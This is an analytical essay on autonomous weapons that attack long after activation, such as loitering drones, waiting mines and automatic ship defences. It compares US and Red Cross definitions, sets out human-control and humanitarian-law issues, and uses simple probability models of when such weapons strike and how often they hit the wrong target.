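# Autonomous weapons that strike long after activation: predictability, human control and the operator interface

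## What an autonomous weapon decides and what people decide

Once a person has launched an autonomous weapon or switched it on, it can pick out a target and attack it without anyone approving the strike. Examples include a ship's air-defence gun running in automatic mode and a drone that circles over an area until its sensors register something it can attack. A landmine arguably counts too. A remotely piloted drone does not count if its pilot chooses the target and fires. A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence (AI), as the Turkish broadcaster A News pointed out in November 2026.

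Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow tasks like shooting down incoming missiles, where a person would react too slowly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives two examples of more offensive weapons. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. The Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years, and the resulting rules may be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

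Activation is the human act (launching the weapon, laying it, or switching it to automatic) after which the weapon can attack without further human input. An engagement is the weapon's application of force to one particular target. The gap between the two can be short, but *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, also considers gaps of hours, days, weeks and even months. "Deferred engagement" here means an engagement that comes a substantial and uncertain time after activation, at a moment that the weapon's sensors and software determine.

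### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to stop enemy tanks from using a road. A commander, who authorises the use of the weapon, decides the purpose of the attack, the stretch of road it covers and the hours when it can take place. An operator launches a drone. A sensor on the drone detects an object. Software classifies the object as a tank, tracks it and ranks it against other objects in view. Then either a person or the software selects this tank as the target. The remaining steps are the timing of the shot, the final approach and the explosion.

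A machine can perform every step after launch, but most weapons in use split the steps between the machine and people, and the split varies from weapon to weapon. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software on the drones could correct the flight path if the radio signal failed. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the same war have software that takes control for the last 500 metres. If the pilot has already chosen the target by then, the machine only homes in on it.

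Software can also find targets long before anyone launches a weapon. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. This use of AI raises its own problems, but a system that proposes targets and lets a person decide whether to fire is not an autonomous weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues use "decide", when it refers to a machine, to mean the ability to select a course of action from objectives and criteria that people defined beforehand. People therefore make decisions at several points in the drone attack. Engineers choose what the software will treat as a tank, the commander chooses the road and the hours, and the operator launches the drone. With an autonomous weapon, people no longer choose the specific tank to strike, or the moment and surroundings in which to strike it.

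### The American categories

The best-known official definitions are based on one step, target selection. They come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09.

An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. It can still attack without human input. A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. As long as a person chooses the targets, the weapon may do nearly everything else in the tank example, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential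 targets, cueing them to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the "loop" vocabulary that is common in public debate.

| Category | Who selects the target | Human role after activation | Common label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; a "fire and forget" missile needs none | Human in the loop | Homing missile fired at a chosen target |
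| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Monitor, and stop an engagement if necessary | Human on the loop | Air defence in automatic mode with an operator watching |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | None required | Human out of the loop | Harpy, arguably |

The definitions date from January 2023, and their wording may change in a later version. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. He signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon also approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revision describes current practice as human in the loop and envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, according to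 *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Real weapons can be hard to categorize, partly because the categories depend on how people intend to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous in practice. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says a human operator performs its strikes from start to finish. However, a 2021 report to the UN Security Council led some analysts to conclude that the drone had attacked people in Libya without any data link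 to an operator, which the manufacturer disputes.

The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews fire them in such a way that, when the seeker switches on, the chosen target is probably the only one in its view. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and the seeker may be unable to tell the chosen target from another of the same kind. The crew therefore selects the target through where and when it fires, and that selection holds only while the scene stays roughly as the crew expected.

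Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack starts out as semi-autonomous because the formation counts as a "specific target group". By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

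The directive's glossary partly answers this by excluding a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, from the meaning of the term, so the drones may not attack just any tank. But the Department of Defense does not specify how far a group may disperse and still be the group that the operator selected. In this example, the drones' category became doubtful after twenty minutes and some evasive driving, although the drones had not changed.

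### What the user does not know

The Red Cross definition is worded much like the American one: an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. But the Red Cross draws a different conclusion from it. As Boulanin and colleagues explain, something in the environment triggers the weapon, so the user does not know, or choose, the specific target, time or place of the strike.

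This approach is based on what a person knows at the moment of activation, whereas the American categories are based on the division of labour between operator and machine. The two approaches classify most weapons the same way. They differ on mines, which the Department of Defense excludes from the directive and which the SIPRI and Red Cross study treats as arguably one of the oldest and crudest kinds of autonomous weapon. The broader view is more useful for a study of delay, since a mine can strike longer after activation than almost any other weapon. It also makes clear that the operator of a supervised weapon knows no more about the target at activation than anyone else and can only hope to learn what it is in time to object, which the label "operator-supervised" can hide.

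The user of a weapon may know some of the target, time and place of a strike without knowing the rest. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that human operators directed the drone towards the station and onboard software then picked the specific object, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. This reconstruction is not certain, because it is based on wreckage, including a small computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. If it is right, people chose the place and, within narrow limits, the time, while software chose the object. Whether the weapon counts as autonomous under the American definition depends on whether the operators' target was the station or the tanks.

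### The target profile

The user knows, or should know, what kind of thing the weapon will attack. This is called the target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. Sensors measure traits such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with the profile. When they match, the weapon applies force.

Suppose the engineers behind the drone on the tank road write a profile for tanks. A sensor cannot directly measure whether something is an enemy tank, so they describe a large object with a certain outline and a hot engine, moving at the speed of a heavy vehicle. A bulldozer driving to a building site might match this profile, while a tank that has stood under netting all night with a cold engine might not. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender matches as well as any other, because the sensors do not measure the crew's intention.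 Engineers could add a rule about white flags, but Boulanin and colleagues argue that this would not replace a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances.

A profile works best when an object's physical traits indicate its legal status. Warships and incoming missiles are military by their nature, so a user who activates a weapon against them can reasonably assume that whatever matches the profile will be a lawful target, provided its nature will not change while the weapon is active. A bridge, however, is a lawful target only when its location, purpose or use makes it one, and its shape is the same whether or not it is a lawful target.

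### Where people can exert control

Since the user cannot choose the individual target, control has to come from somewhere else. Boulanin and colleagues identify three places for it.

People can limit the weapon's settings, or "parameters of use". These cover the types of target, the task, where and how long the weapon operates, the effects of the warhead, and mechanisms that shut the weapon down. The directive also has a requirement about time and area. For the drone on the tank road, the settings are the tank profile, the stretch of road and the hours.

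Commanders can also control the environment in which the weapon operates, either by using it only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it is active. Air-defence crews warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay away, and armies have fenced off minefields and put up signs. These measures have had mixed results, and fences and signs did so little to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines that states banned those mines by treaty in 1997.

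The last of the three is supervision during use, in which a person watches the weapon and can override or deactivate it. Unlike the other two, it lets someone respond to events nobody foresaw at activation, but requires a working connection, an attentive operator and enough time. The SIPRI and Red Cross study stated in 2020 that all existing autonomous weapons operated under direct human supervision. The study also says that nobody can supervise landmines, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 claim, and the later reports about the V2U cast further doubt on that claim.

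The three can partly make up for one another. On an empty stretch of sea, tight settings may be enough. In a town, a commander's assumptions can go out of date within minutes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the user there would need limits on time and area as well as supervision for as long as the weapon is active.

### The duties that stay with people

The legal reason for this control is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties matter most here.

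- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only against the former or against civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
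- **Precaution:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and to minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

These duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, not the weapon. They also depend on facts that can change. A house that enemy soldiers use may be a military objective in the morning and stop being one when they leave at noon. A commander could activate a weapon against it at nine, judging correctly on good information, and the weapon could still strike a civilian house at one o'clock.

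How much this matters depends partly on what counts as the human decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American view is that people can exercise judgment over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to employ it. In Boulanin and colleagues' view, this account leaves out the chance not to shoot. Once the weapon is active, a match with the target profile leads to force unless a supervisor has the time and the means to stop it.

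When the weapon strikes within seconds of activation, the two views rarely lead to different results, because the scene is still the one the commander judged. When it strikes hours later, the people and surroundings may be different, and it is less clear how much of the strike a person decided.

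## How a delay between activation and attack arises

"Deferred engagement" has no settled official definition. There is also no settled international definition of "autonomous weapon", and government experts were still negotiating a draft description in August 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Estonian language portal Sõnaveeb defines a related term, *ground loitering munition*, as a self-propelled munition whose route can include idle periods and which can abandon an attack. But this term covers only one type of weapon, and the same delay can arise with a mine or a gun.

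The working definition from the previous section covers any weapon that determines the moment of its own attack after a substantial and uncertain delay. A delay is substantial if the scene that the commander judged could have changed in the meantime, which might take a few minutes on a busy road and days on an empty stretch of sea. To test a weapon against the definition, one can ask what people fixed at activation, what they left open, how long the delay can last and whether anyone can call the weapon back.

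### A missile and a drone that attack the same kind of target

The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy drone both attack surface-to-air missile sites. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, a HARM has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles. A Harpy can search for 2.5 hours, about 33 times as long, and cover more than 300 miles.

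When a crew fires a homing missile at a site it has chosen, it fixes the target and the place, and the distance and the missile's speed determine when the missile strikes. The seeker steers the missile, but its field of view is narrow and the missile has little ability to loiter in search of another target, according to *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. People can't control or recall such a "fire and forget" weapon after its release, but the engagement isn't deferred in the sense used here.

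Some weapons leave slightly more undecided at release. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each one selects its own armoured vehicle. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that one bomb covers at best an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. He treats the weapon as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the group. The sensors select the individual vehicles, but they do so just after release and within a small area.

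The crew of a Harpy drone chooses only the type of target and the search area. Which radar the drone attacks, and where and when, depends on what it detects. The enemy can affect the timing without knowing it, because switching on a radar may give a Harpy overhead the signal it is searching for.

Brookings takes its definition of a loitering munition from the researcher Paul Scharre, who describes a weapon that searches, decides and attacks without anyone being able to intervene. By that definition, a Harpy can't be recalled. But the definition doesn't fit every drone called a loitering munition. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that a person normally supervises the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher. The word "loitering" describes how a weapon flies and doesn't specify who decides on the attack.

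### Weapons that lie in wait

The United States fielded the CAPTOR naval mine in 1979. It was a torpedo in a capsule, which aircraft, ships or submarines could lay in deep water, to be anchored to the ocean floor. Its sonar listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a hostile submarine, it would release the torpedo, which then homed in. The mine was meant to deny Soviet submarines the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, according to *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph.

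Whoever laid a CAPTOR mine chose the type of target and, to within the torpedo's range, the location of the attack. The timing depended on when a submarine passed, and if none did, the mine never fired. A CAPTOR's user therefore knew more than a Harpy's user about where the strike would happen, but less about when. According to Work, the mine needed no human oversight or intervention after activation. Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, considers mines less autonomous because they cannot move and search for targets. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not affect the delay.

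In the war in Ukraine, both sides hide small explosive drones beside roads, on roofs or in bushes to wait for a passing target. In *What Are Russia's Sleeper Drones*, Khomenko reports that the drones wait for hours or days in a low-power standby mode. Small Wars Journal's *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines* (2025) relays a New Scientist report that some Russian drones carry cheap solar panels, which let them wait indefinitely.

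A person usually decides when these drones attack, even though they are compared to mines. Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed* describes an operator who monitors the area and wakes the drone when a target comes within range. Most of the ambushes use drones on a fibre-optic cable because a radio-controlled drone tends to lose its signal as it descends to the ground, according to UNIAN's *"Міни, що літають", змінюють правила війни в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of a Forbes article. A Ukrainian commander in the article says that operators tire from watching a screen for hours and that artificial intelligence could relieve them. He says full autonomy is technically feasible but crosses a critical line, because a person would no longer choose the target.

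Under the working definition, an ambush with an operator at the screen is not a deferred engagement, even if the drone has waited all night. While it waits, the drone cannot attack without further human input, so activation comes only at the end. The operator decides how long to wait while watching the road live.

Other reports are less clear. *На Украине рассказали о новой тактике российских дроноводов* (Gazeta.ru, August 2026) relayed a claim by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, that a hidden Russian device detects passing vehicles with a microphone. Footage showed a drone taking off and attacking a pickup truck. The microphone could simply alert an operator, and Gazeta.ru does not report who or what ordered the attack.

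Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, made a stronger claim about the other side. *Эксперт рассказал о новой тактике ВСУ с "дронами-ждунами"* (Захарова, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, quotes him as saying that Ukrainian drones left on roads explode when a microphone or motion sensor registers a person or vehicle nearby. The reports cited here contain no independent confirmation of this, and Knutov is commenting on an enemy's weapons. If he is right, those drones work as mines and their engagements are deferred. A driver passing one could not tell which arrangement was in use.

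### A gun on automatic and a drone without its link

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that shoots at incoming missiles. Heller cites it as an autonomous weapon that navies have long used for defence. Weapons like this can fire long after they are activated, even though only seconds may pass between detecting a missile and shooting at it. Deveraux notes that defensive systems find no targets during most of the time they are switched on, and that operators eventually return them to a semi-autonomous mode or shut them down.

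A crew that switches a Phalanx to automatic therefore chooses the kind of threat it will attack and the area around the ship it will cover, but not the specific target or the time of the attack, so the system meets the working definition. Deveraux prefers to call such systems "human-machine teaming" rather than autonomous weapons, because operators monitor them and can override an engagement. But he accepts that the speed of an attack may make this oversight less meaningful. The crew can switch off the automatic mode at any time before a target appears, but has only seconds to do so afterward.

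Activation is harder to identify when a drone continues alone after losing its link, because its own side does not cut the link. The earlier choice to launch the drone in a mode that lets it continue counts as activation. Enemy jamming may then determine when the unsupervised part of the flight begins.

If a drone loses its link after the operator has chosen a target, it resembles a homing missile. If the operator was still looking for a target and the drone's software can select one, the drone resembles a Harpy for the rest of its flight. The Russian V2U would belong with the Harpy if the reports that Just Security relays are correct. In both cases, the operator can't recall the drone unless the link returns.

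| Weapon | Fixed at activation | Left open | Length of the gap | Recall | Deferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen site (HARM) | Object, place and approximate moment | Little, if the target stays put | About 4.5 minutes | None after release | No |
| Searching drone (Harpy) | Kind of target and search area | Which radar, where and when | Up to 2.5 hours | None, on Scharre's definition | Yes |
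| Waiting naval mine (CAPTOR) | Kind of target and position of the mine | Which submarine and when | Until a submarine comes or the mine stops working | No intervention after activation | Yes |
| Roadside drone with an operator | Object and place, when the operator sends it to attack | Little | Seconds, after hours or days of waiting | Possible while the control link holds | No |
| Roadside drone with a sensor trigger, if reports are right | Place and trigger | Who or what, and when | Possibly hours or days | Not publicly established | Yes |
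| Defensive gun in automatic mode (Phalanx) | Kind of threat and space around the ship | Which object and when | As long as the mode stays on | Possible, but within seconds once a target appears | Yes |
| Drone that loses its link while searching | Target profile and search area | Which object, where and when | Up to the rest of the flight | None unless the link returns | Yes |

### Delays of other kinds

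Some of the delay in military operations is latency, the time signals take to travel and computers take to process them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* notes that American systems already allow for such delays. Latency can make a pilot miss or act on a slightly outdated picture. But if a drone responds a second after the pilot presses a button, the pilot, not software, has still chosen the target and the moment of attack.

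Slow approval delays a strike before the weapon is activated. A request to strike may pass through several headquarters and reach a minister, and the target may leave in the meantime. A report on targeting covered by UK Defence Journal attributes part of this problem in Britain to habit and culture, and argues that officials and ministers will have to become more comfortable with delegation. Late approval, like a deferred engagement, can rest on old information. But because the weapon has not yet been activated, whoever gives approval can first ask for the target to be checked again.

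Designers can also add a pause between finding a target and striking it, to give a person time to object. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds, with exceptions for urgent defence. A Harpy with such a pause would still search for up to 2.5 hours, so its strike could still come long after activation, but a person would have a chance to stop it.

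### Why armed forces want the delay

Deveraux makes the military case largely by describing missions. Air-defence radars are difficult to find and can cover large areas, so a weapon that hunts them needs to stay in the air for a long time and search deep in enemy territory. Command posts and rocket launchers are also hard to find. In his scenario, a headquarters with limited aircraft and crews uses them to watch a few areas while autonomous weapons search others. The weapons might look for tents with strong radio emissions or for the distinctive shape of a rocket pod.

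Persistent drones can also deny ground to an enemy. Deveraux imagines an aerial minefield of drones that circle over a stretch of land or a supply route. Commanders could switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic through, move it elsewhere the same day, and shut it down for good without leaving unexploded mines behind. On a supply route, the drones might attack when they detect three or more vehicles together or a vehicle carrying bulk fuel. Three civilian lorries could meet the first condition, though Deveraux also suggests limiting such minefields to armoured or tracked vehicles.

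Deveraux would allow the aerial minefield to run without human monitoring where distance, poor communications or a shortage of people rule it out, and he accepts that the drones could strike without anyone on their own side knowing. But a commander needs a working link to switch the drones off. Without one, the aerial minefield loses much of its advantage over mines in the ground, unless somebody set a time limit before launch.

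Jammed links are a separate reason for autonomy, but a limited one. According to the CNAS presentation, an unmanned aircraft can strike a fixed target, approved in advance, with no communications at all. A person can also approve new targets over a connection about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem. A weapon needs to select its own targets mainly when there is no connection and the force wants to hunt moving targets or wants an unmanned vehicle to be able to defend itself.

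Militaries developed several searching weapons in the 1980s and 1990s, but commanders were reluctant to launch an expensive munition into an area where it might find nothing. Deveraux argues that cheap, mass-produced drones and better target recognition now make such launches worthwhile. If so, limiting launches without a known target will depend more on explicit rules, because commanders will be less reluctant to make them.

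Deveraux does not think the delay itself puts a weapon beyond human control. He shares the official American view that people exercise their judgment in the decisions they make before activation, and he wants policy to focus more on these decisions than on what an operator can do afterwards. Heller argues similarly from moral philosophy that when an autonomous weapon kills, the person who decided to kill is whoever determined what kinds of people and objects it would target.

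The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) still emphasises that these earlier decisions leave out the particular target. In a joint study with SIPRI, it also warned that autonomy increases the distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Deveraux and Heller give good reasons to hold people responsible for a strike, but a person can be responsible without having known what the strike would hit. A commander who activates a Harpy has decided to attack radars, but being responsible for the launch doesn't mean the commander has judged the particular radar it attacks or whatever is next to that radar at the time.

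### A long flight to a bunker and a short search for vehicles

The length of the delay is a poor measure of how much was uncertain when the commander activated the weapon. Suppose a cruise missile takes two hours to reach an isolated command bunker. At launch, the commander knows the target, its location and, to within a few minutes, the time of impact. The main uncertainty is who will be in or near the bunker by then. Now suppose a drone searches a village road for ten minutes, looking for army lorries. The delay is much shorter, but the commander does not know which vehicle the drone will hit or where on the road it will be, and has even less idea who will be standing beside it.

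In a paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) says that uncertainty about the target, timing and location of an attack grows with a weapon's freedom of action in time and space, and also with the complexity of its task and surroundings. Two American weapons show how much task and surroundings can matter.

Although a CAPTOR mine could lie in wait without supervision, Work judges that the risk of it attacking something by mistake was extremely low. He reasons that there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine responded only to a particular type of sound, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. LOCAAS, a small flying munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War, was meant to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders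 considered the risk of unintended engagements too high.

The leaders worried especially about LOCAAS searching larger areas and flying longer missions. A longer search would presumably have taken it past more objects it could mistake for a launcher. A data link could have let it get an operator's input before going on, but Work notes that this would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

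## What can be known in advance about the time and the target

Probability theory can quantify the concern that kept LOCAAS out of service. A commander who activates a searching or waiting weapon may know roughly how often suitable objects come past, which is enough to estimate how long the weapon will wait and how likely it is to attack the right kind of target. The calculation below assumes that the weapon works exactly as designed, with known error rates and no unexpected faults in its recognition software.

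### A weapon beside the tank road

Suppose a weapon with a single warhead monitors the tank road from the earlier example. All the numbers are invented. A tank passes once every two hours on average, and the weapon attacks 80% of the tanks that pass. Construction vehicles that resemble tanks pass twice an hour, and the weapon attacks 1% of those.

Tanks therefore trigger 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 attacks an hour, and construction vehicles trigger 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 attacks an hour. The combined rate, r, is 0.42 attacks an hour.

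To get from this rate to a waiting time, divide the hour into minutes. The chance of an attack in any one minute is 0.42/60, or 0.7%, so the weapon has a 99.3% chance of getting through a minute without attacking. Its chance of getting through 60 such minutes is 0.993 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 66%. With shorter and shorter slices of time, the answer approaches exp(−0.42), where exp is the exponential function. For a period of T hours, the chance that the weapon has attacked by the end is:

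1 − exp(−rT)

In the example, this chance reaches 5% after about 7 minutes, 50% after about 1.65 hours (the median wait) and 95% after about 7 hours. A commander who activates the weapon at 6:00 a.m. can therefore be 90% confident that it will attack between 6:07 a.m. and shortly after 1:00 p.m. The range is this wide even though the commander knows the average traffic exactly and the weapon works perfectly.

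In the model, the chance of an attack in the next minute is the same however long the weapon has already waited, so waiting doesn't narrow the range of likely attack times. If the weapon has not attacked by eight o'clock, the median wait from then on is another 1.65 hours.

The same rates show what the weapon will probably hit. In any minute, a tank is 20 times as likely as a construction vehicle to trigger it. The chance that the weapon's first engagement is mistakenly against a construction vehicle is therefore 0.02/0.42, or about 5%.

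Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology have used this kind of model for flying munitions. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, counts lookalikes per square kilometre instead of per hour. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, convert the density of objects into an hourly rate by multiplying it by the munition's speed and the width of the strip that its sensor covers. When both targets and lookalikes are scattered at random, their formula for the chance of a correct attack has the same form as the one here. It multiplies the share of triggers that come from real targets by the chance of any attack in the time available.

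### When the traffic changes

Now suppose the enemy moves most of its tanks to another road, so that tank traffic falls tenfold, and the commander doesn't find out. Tanks now trigger 0.04 attacks an hour, while construction vehicles still trigger 0.02. The chance that the next attack is on the wrong target rises from 5% to 0.02/0.06, or about 33%. The weapon is unchanged and still ignores 99 out of 100 construction vehicles.

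The commander's estimate was correct at activation, but it described the traffic on the road as well as the weapon, so it became outdated when the traffic changed.

The 33% is the chance that an attack, whenever it happens, is an error. Over a single hour, the chance that the weapon hits a construction vehicle rises only from 1.6% to 1.9%. The difference grows later because the weapon on the busy road usually uses its warhead on a tank within a few hours, while the one on the quiet road stays armed as many more construction vehicles go past, unless a time limit switches it off.

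Jacques also found that errors depend heavily on the surroundings. His false target attack rate is the density of lookalikes multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks one it encounters. He expects this rate to be much lower for a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. Flight tests can usually provide an estimate of the chance of error per encounter. But the density of lookalikes depends on where and when someone uses the weapon, and it can change after launch.

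Kish and colleagues write that planners can get all the relevant numbers from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (its units and equipment). This seems optimistic for a weapon used near civilians, since a list of enemy units doesn't include local construction vehicles.

Even a recent estimate can be far from the true rate. Suppose the figure of 0.5 tanks an hour came from a scout who counted five tanks on the road in ten hours. The 95% confidence interval for the true average would run from about 0.16 to 1.2 tanks an hour. The chance of a wrong first engagement could then be anywhere from 2% to 13%, even if nothing on the road has changed since the count.

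### What silence can tell the commander

A long wait can be a sign that targets are scarcer than the commander expected. Suppose that, at activation, the commander sees a 10% chance that the enemy has already abandoned the road, which would cut tank traffic tenfold. The chance that the first engagement is wrong, averaged over both possibilities, is then about 8%.

Five hours then pass without an attack. A wait that long has a probability of 12% on the busy road and 74% on the quiet road. By Bayes' rule, the commander should raise the chance that the enemy has abandoned the road from 10% to about 40%, and the chance that the next engagement will be wrong to about 16%. Five quiet hours do not mean that a tank is due.

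This inference requires the commander to know that the weapon hasn't attacked yet, which may be difficult if it is far away and out of contact. The inference also works only for some kinds of change. Suppose tank traffic stays the same, but a new building site brings ten times as many construction vehicles. The chance of a wrong engagement again rises to 33%, but the median wait falls from 1.65 hours to about 1.2 hours. The commander would see no unusual delay and might find the early strike reassuring.

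### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula assumes that traffic arrives at a constant average rate. If the rate changes, rT has to be replaced with the sum of the triggers expected in each hour. Kish and colleagues give a general version of this kind. If tank traffic on the road falls to a tenth of its earlier rate after the first hour, for example, the chance of an attack within six hours is 51%, but a commander relying on the old rate would put it at 92%.

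A second assumption is that vehicles arrive independently, but tanks often travel in columns. Suppose tanks still average one every two hours but come in columns of ten, one column every 20 hours. The first column is almost certain to trigger the weapon, which can attack only one tank, so the other nine do not make a correct first attack any more likely. Columns therefore trigger attacks at a rate of only 0.05 an hour, and the chance of a wrong engagement is 0.02/0.07, or about 29%.

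| Traffic on the road | Median wait | 90% range | Chance that the first engagement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 1.65 hours | 7 minutes to 7 hours | 5% |
| Tank traffic falls tenfold | 11.6 hours | 51 minutes to 50 hours | 33% |
| Construction traffic rises tenfold | 1.2 hours | 5 minutes to 5 hours | 33% |
| Same number of tanks, in columns of ten | 9.9 hours | 44 minutes to 43 hours | 29% |

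A commander who knew only the average number of tanks could not tell the first row from the last.

Errors can also come in groups. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of lookalike, which a munition attacks 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. With the mix he assumes, the average is 10%. But if one munition has already attacked an object by mistake, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5%, because the object is more likely to be of the most confusing kind. On the tank road, the same few construction vehicles might go back and forth all day. If one of them looks particularly like a tank, each of its trips is more likely than average to end in a mistaken attack.

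The model also leaves out how the enemy reacts to the weapon. A real enemy may learn about the weapon and stop using the road, while civilians who haven't heard about it keep driving. The weapon's next attack is then less reliable because its presence has reduced tank traffic. Enemies can also hide among civilians. According to an article on naval tactics by the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), a warship can travel in normal shipping lanes and imitate the behaviour of merchant ships.

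Finally, the model counts only what triggers the weapon. It treats an attack on a tank as correct even if a bus is passing beside the tank, so the 5% leaves out some of what the law on proportionality requires a commander to consider.

### A ship that keeps moving

The weapons discussed so far stay in one area while traffic passes. A long-range missile fired at a ship raises a different problem, because the ship moves during the flight.

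A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 10 nautical miles in half an hour. If its course is unknown, it could then be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 nautical miles and an area of about 314 square nautical miles. After an hour, the radius is 20 nautical miles and the area about 1,257 square nautical miles. Doubling the time makes the area four times as large, because the area is proportional to the square of the radius.

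The relevant period begins at the last sighting of the ship, which may be long before launch. The table assumes a half-hour flight and, for illustration, one neutral ship in every 500 square nautical miles.

| Age of the sighting at launch | Time since the sighting when the missile arrives | Area in which the ship could be (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 314 | Fewer than 1 |
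| 6 minutes | 36 minutes | 452 | About 1 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 2,827 | About 6 |
| 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 15,394 | About 31 |

A larger search area makes the target harder to find and also contains more ships the missile could attack by mistake. Jacques' formula combines the two effects for a munition with one warhead looking for one target. If the munition searches 50 square kilometres and would make on average one false attack per 100 square kilometres, it has a 79% chance of reaching the target before attacking something else. If the false attack rate is ten times higher, the chance falls to 20%.

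The full circle is a worst case, since ships usually have a destination. An article in The Submarine Review, written when the US Navy had just introduced its anti-ship Tomahawk missile, argues that planners should track a distant ship, and that they had wrongly come to think of it as a point on a map that could flee in any direction. In its example, a coast watcher sees an enemy cruiser leave port at high speed, heading northwest. Later sonar contacts along the cruiser's route give its approximate course and speed, so a submarine can aim ahead of it. If such reports narrow the course to a 60-degree sector, the area shrinks to a sixth of the circle, but the estimate then depends on the ship keeping to its course.

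### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy started the Tomahawk programme in the early 1970s to get a long-range anti-ship missile, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, though the Tomahawk is best known for attacking targets on land. The Navy was already developing a shorter-range missile, the Harpoon.

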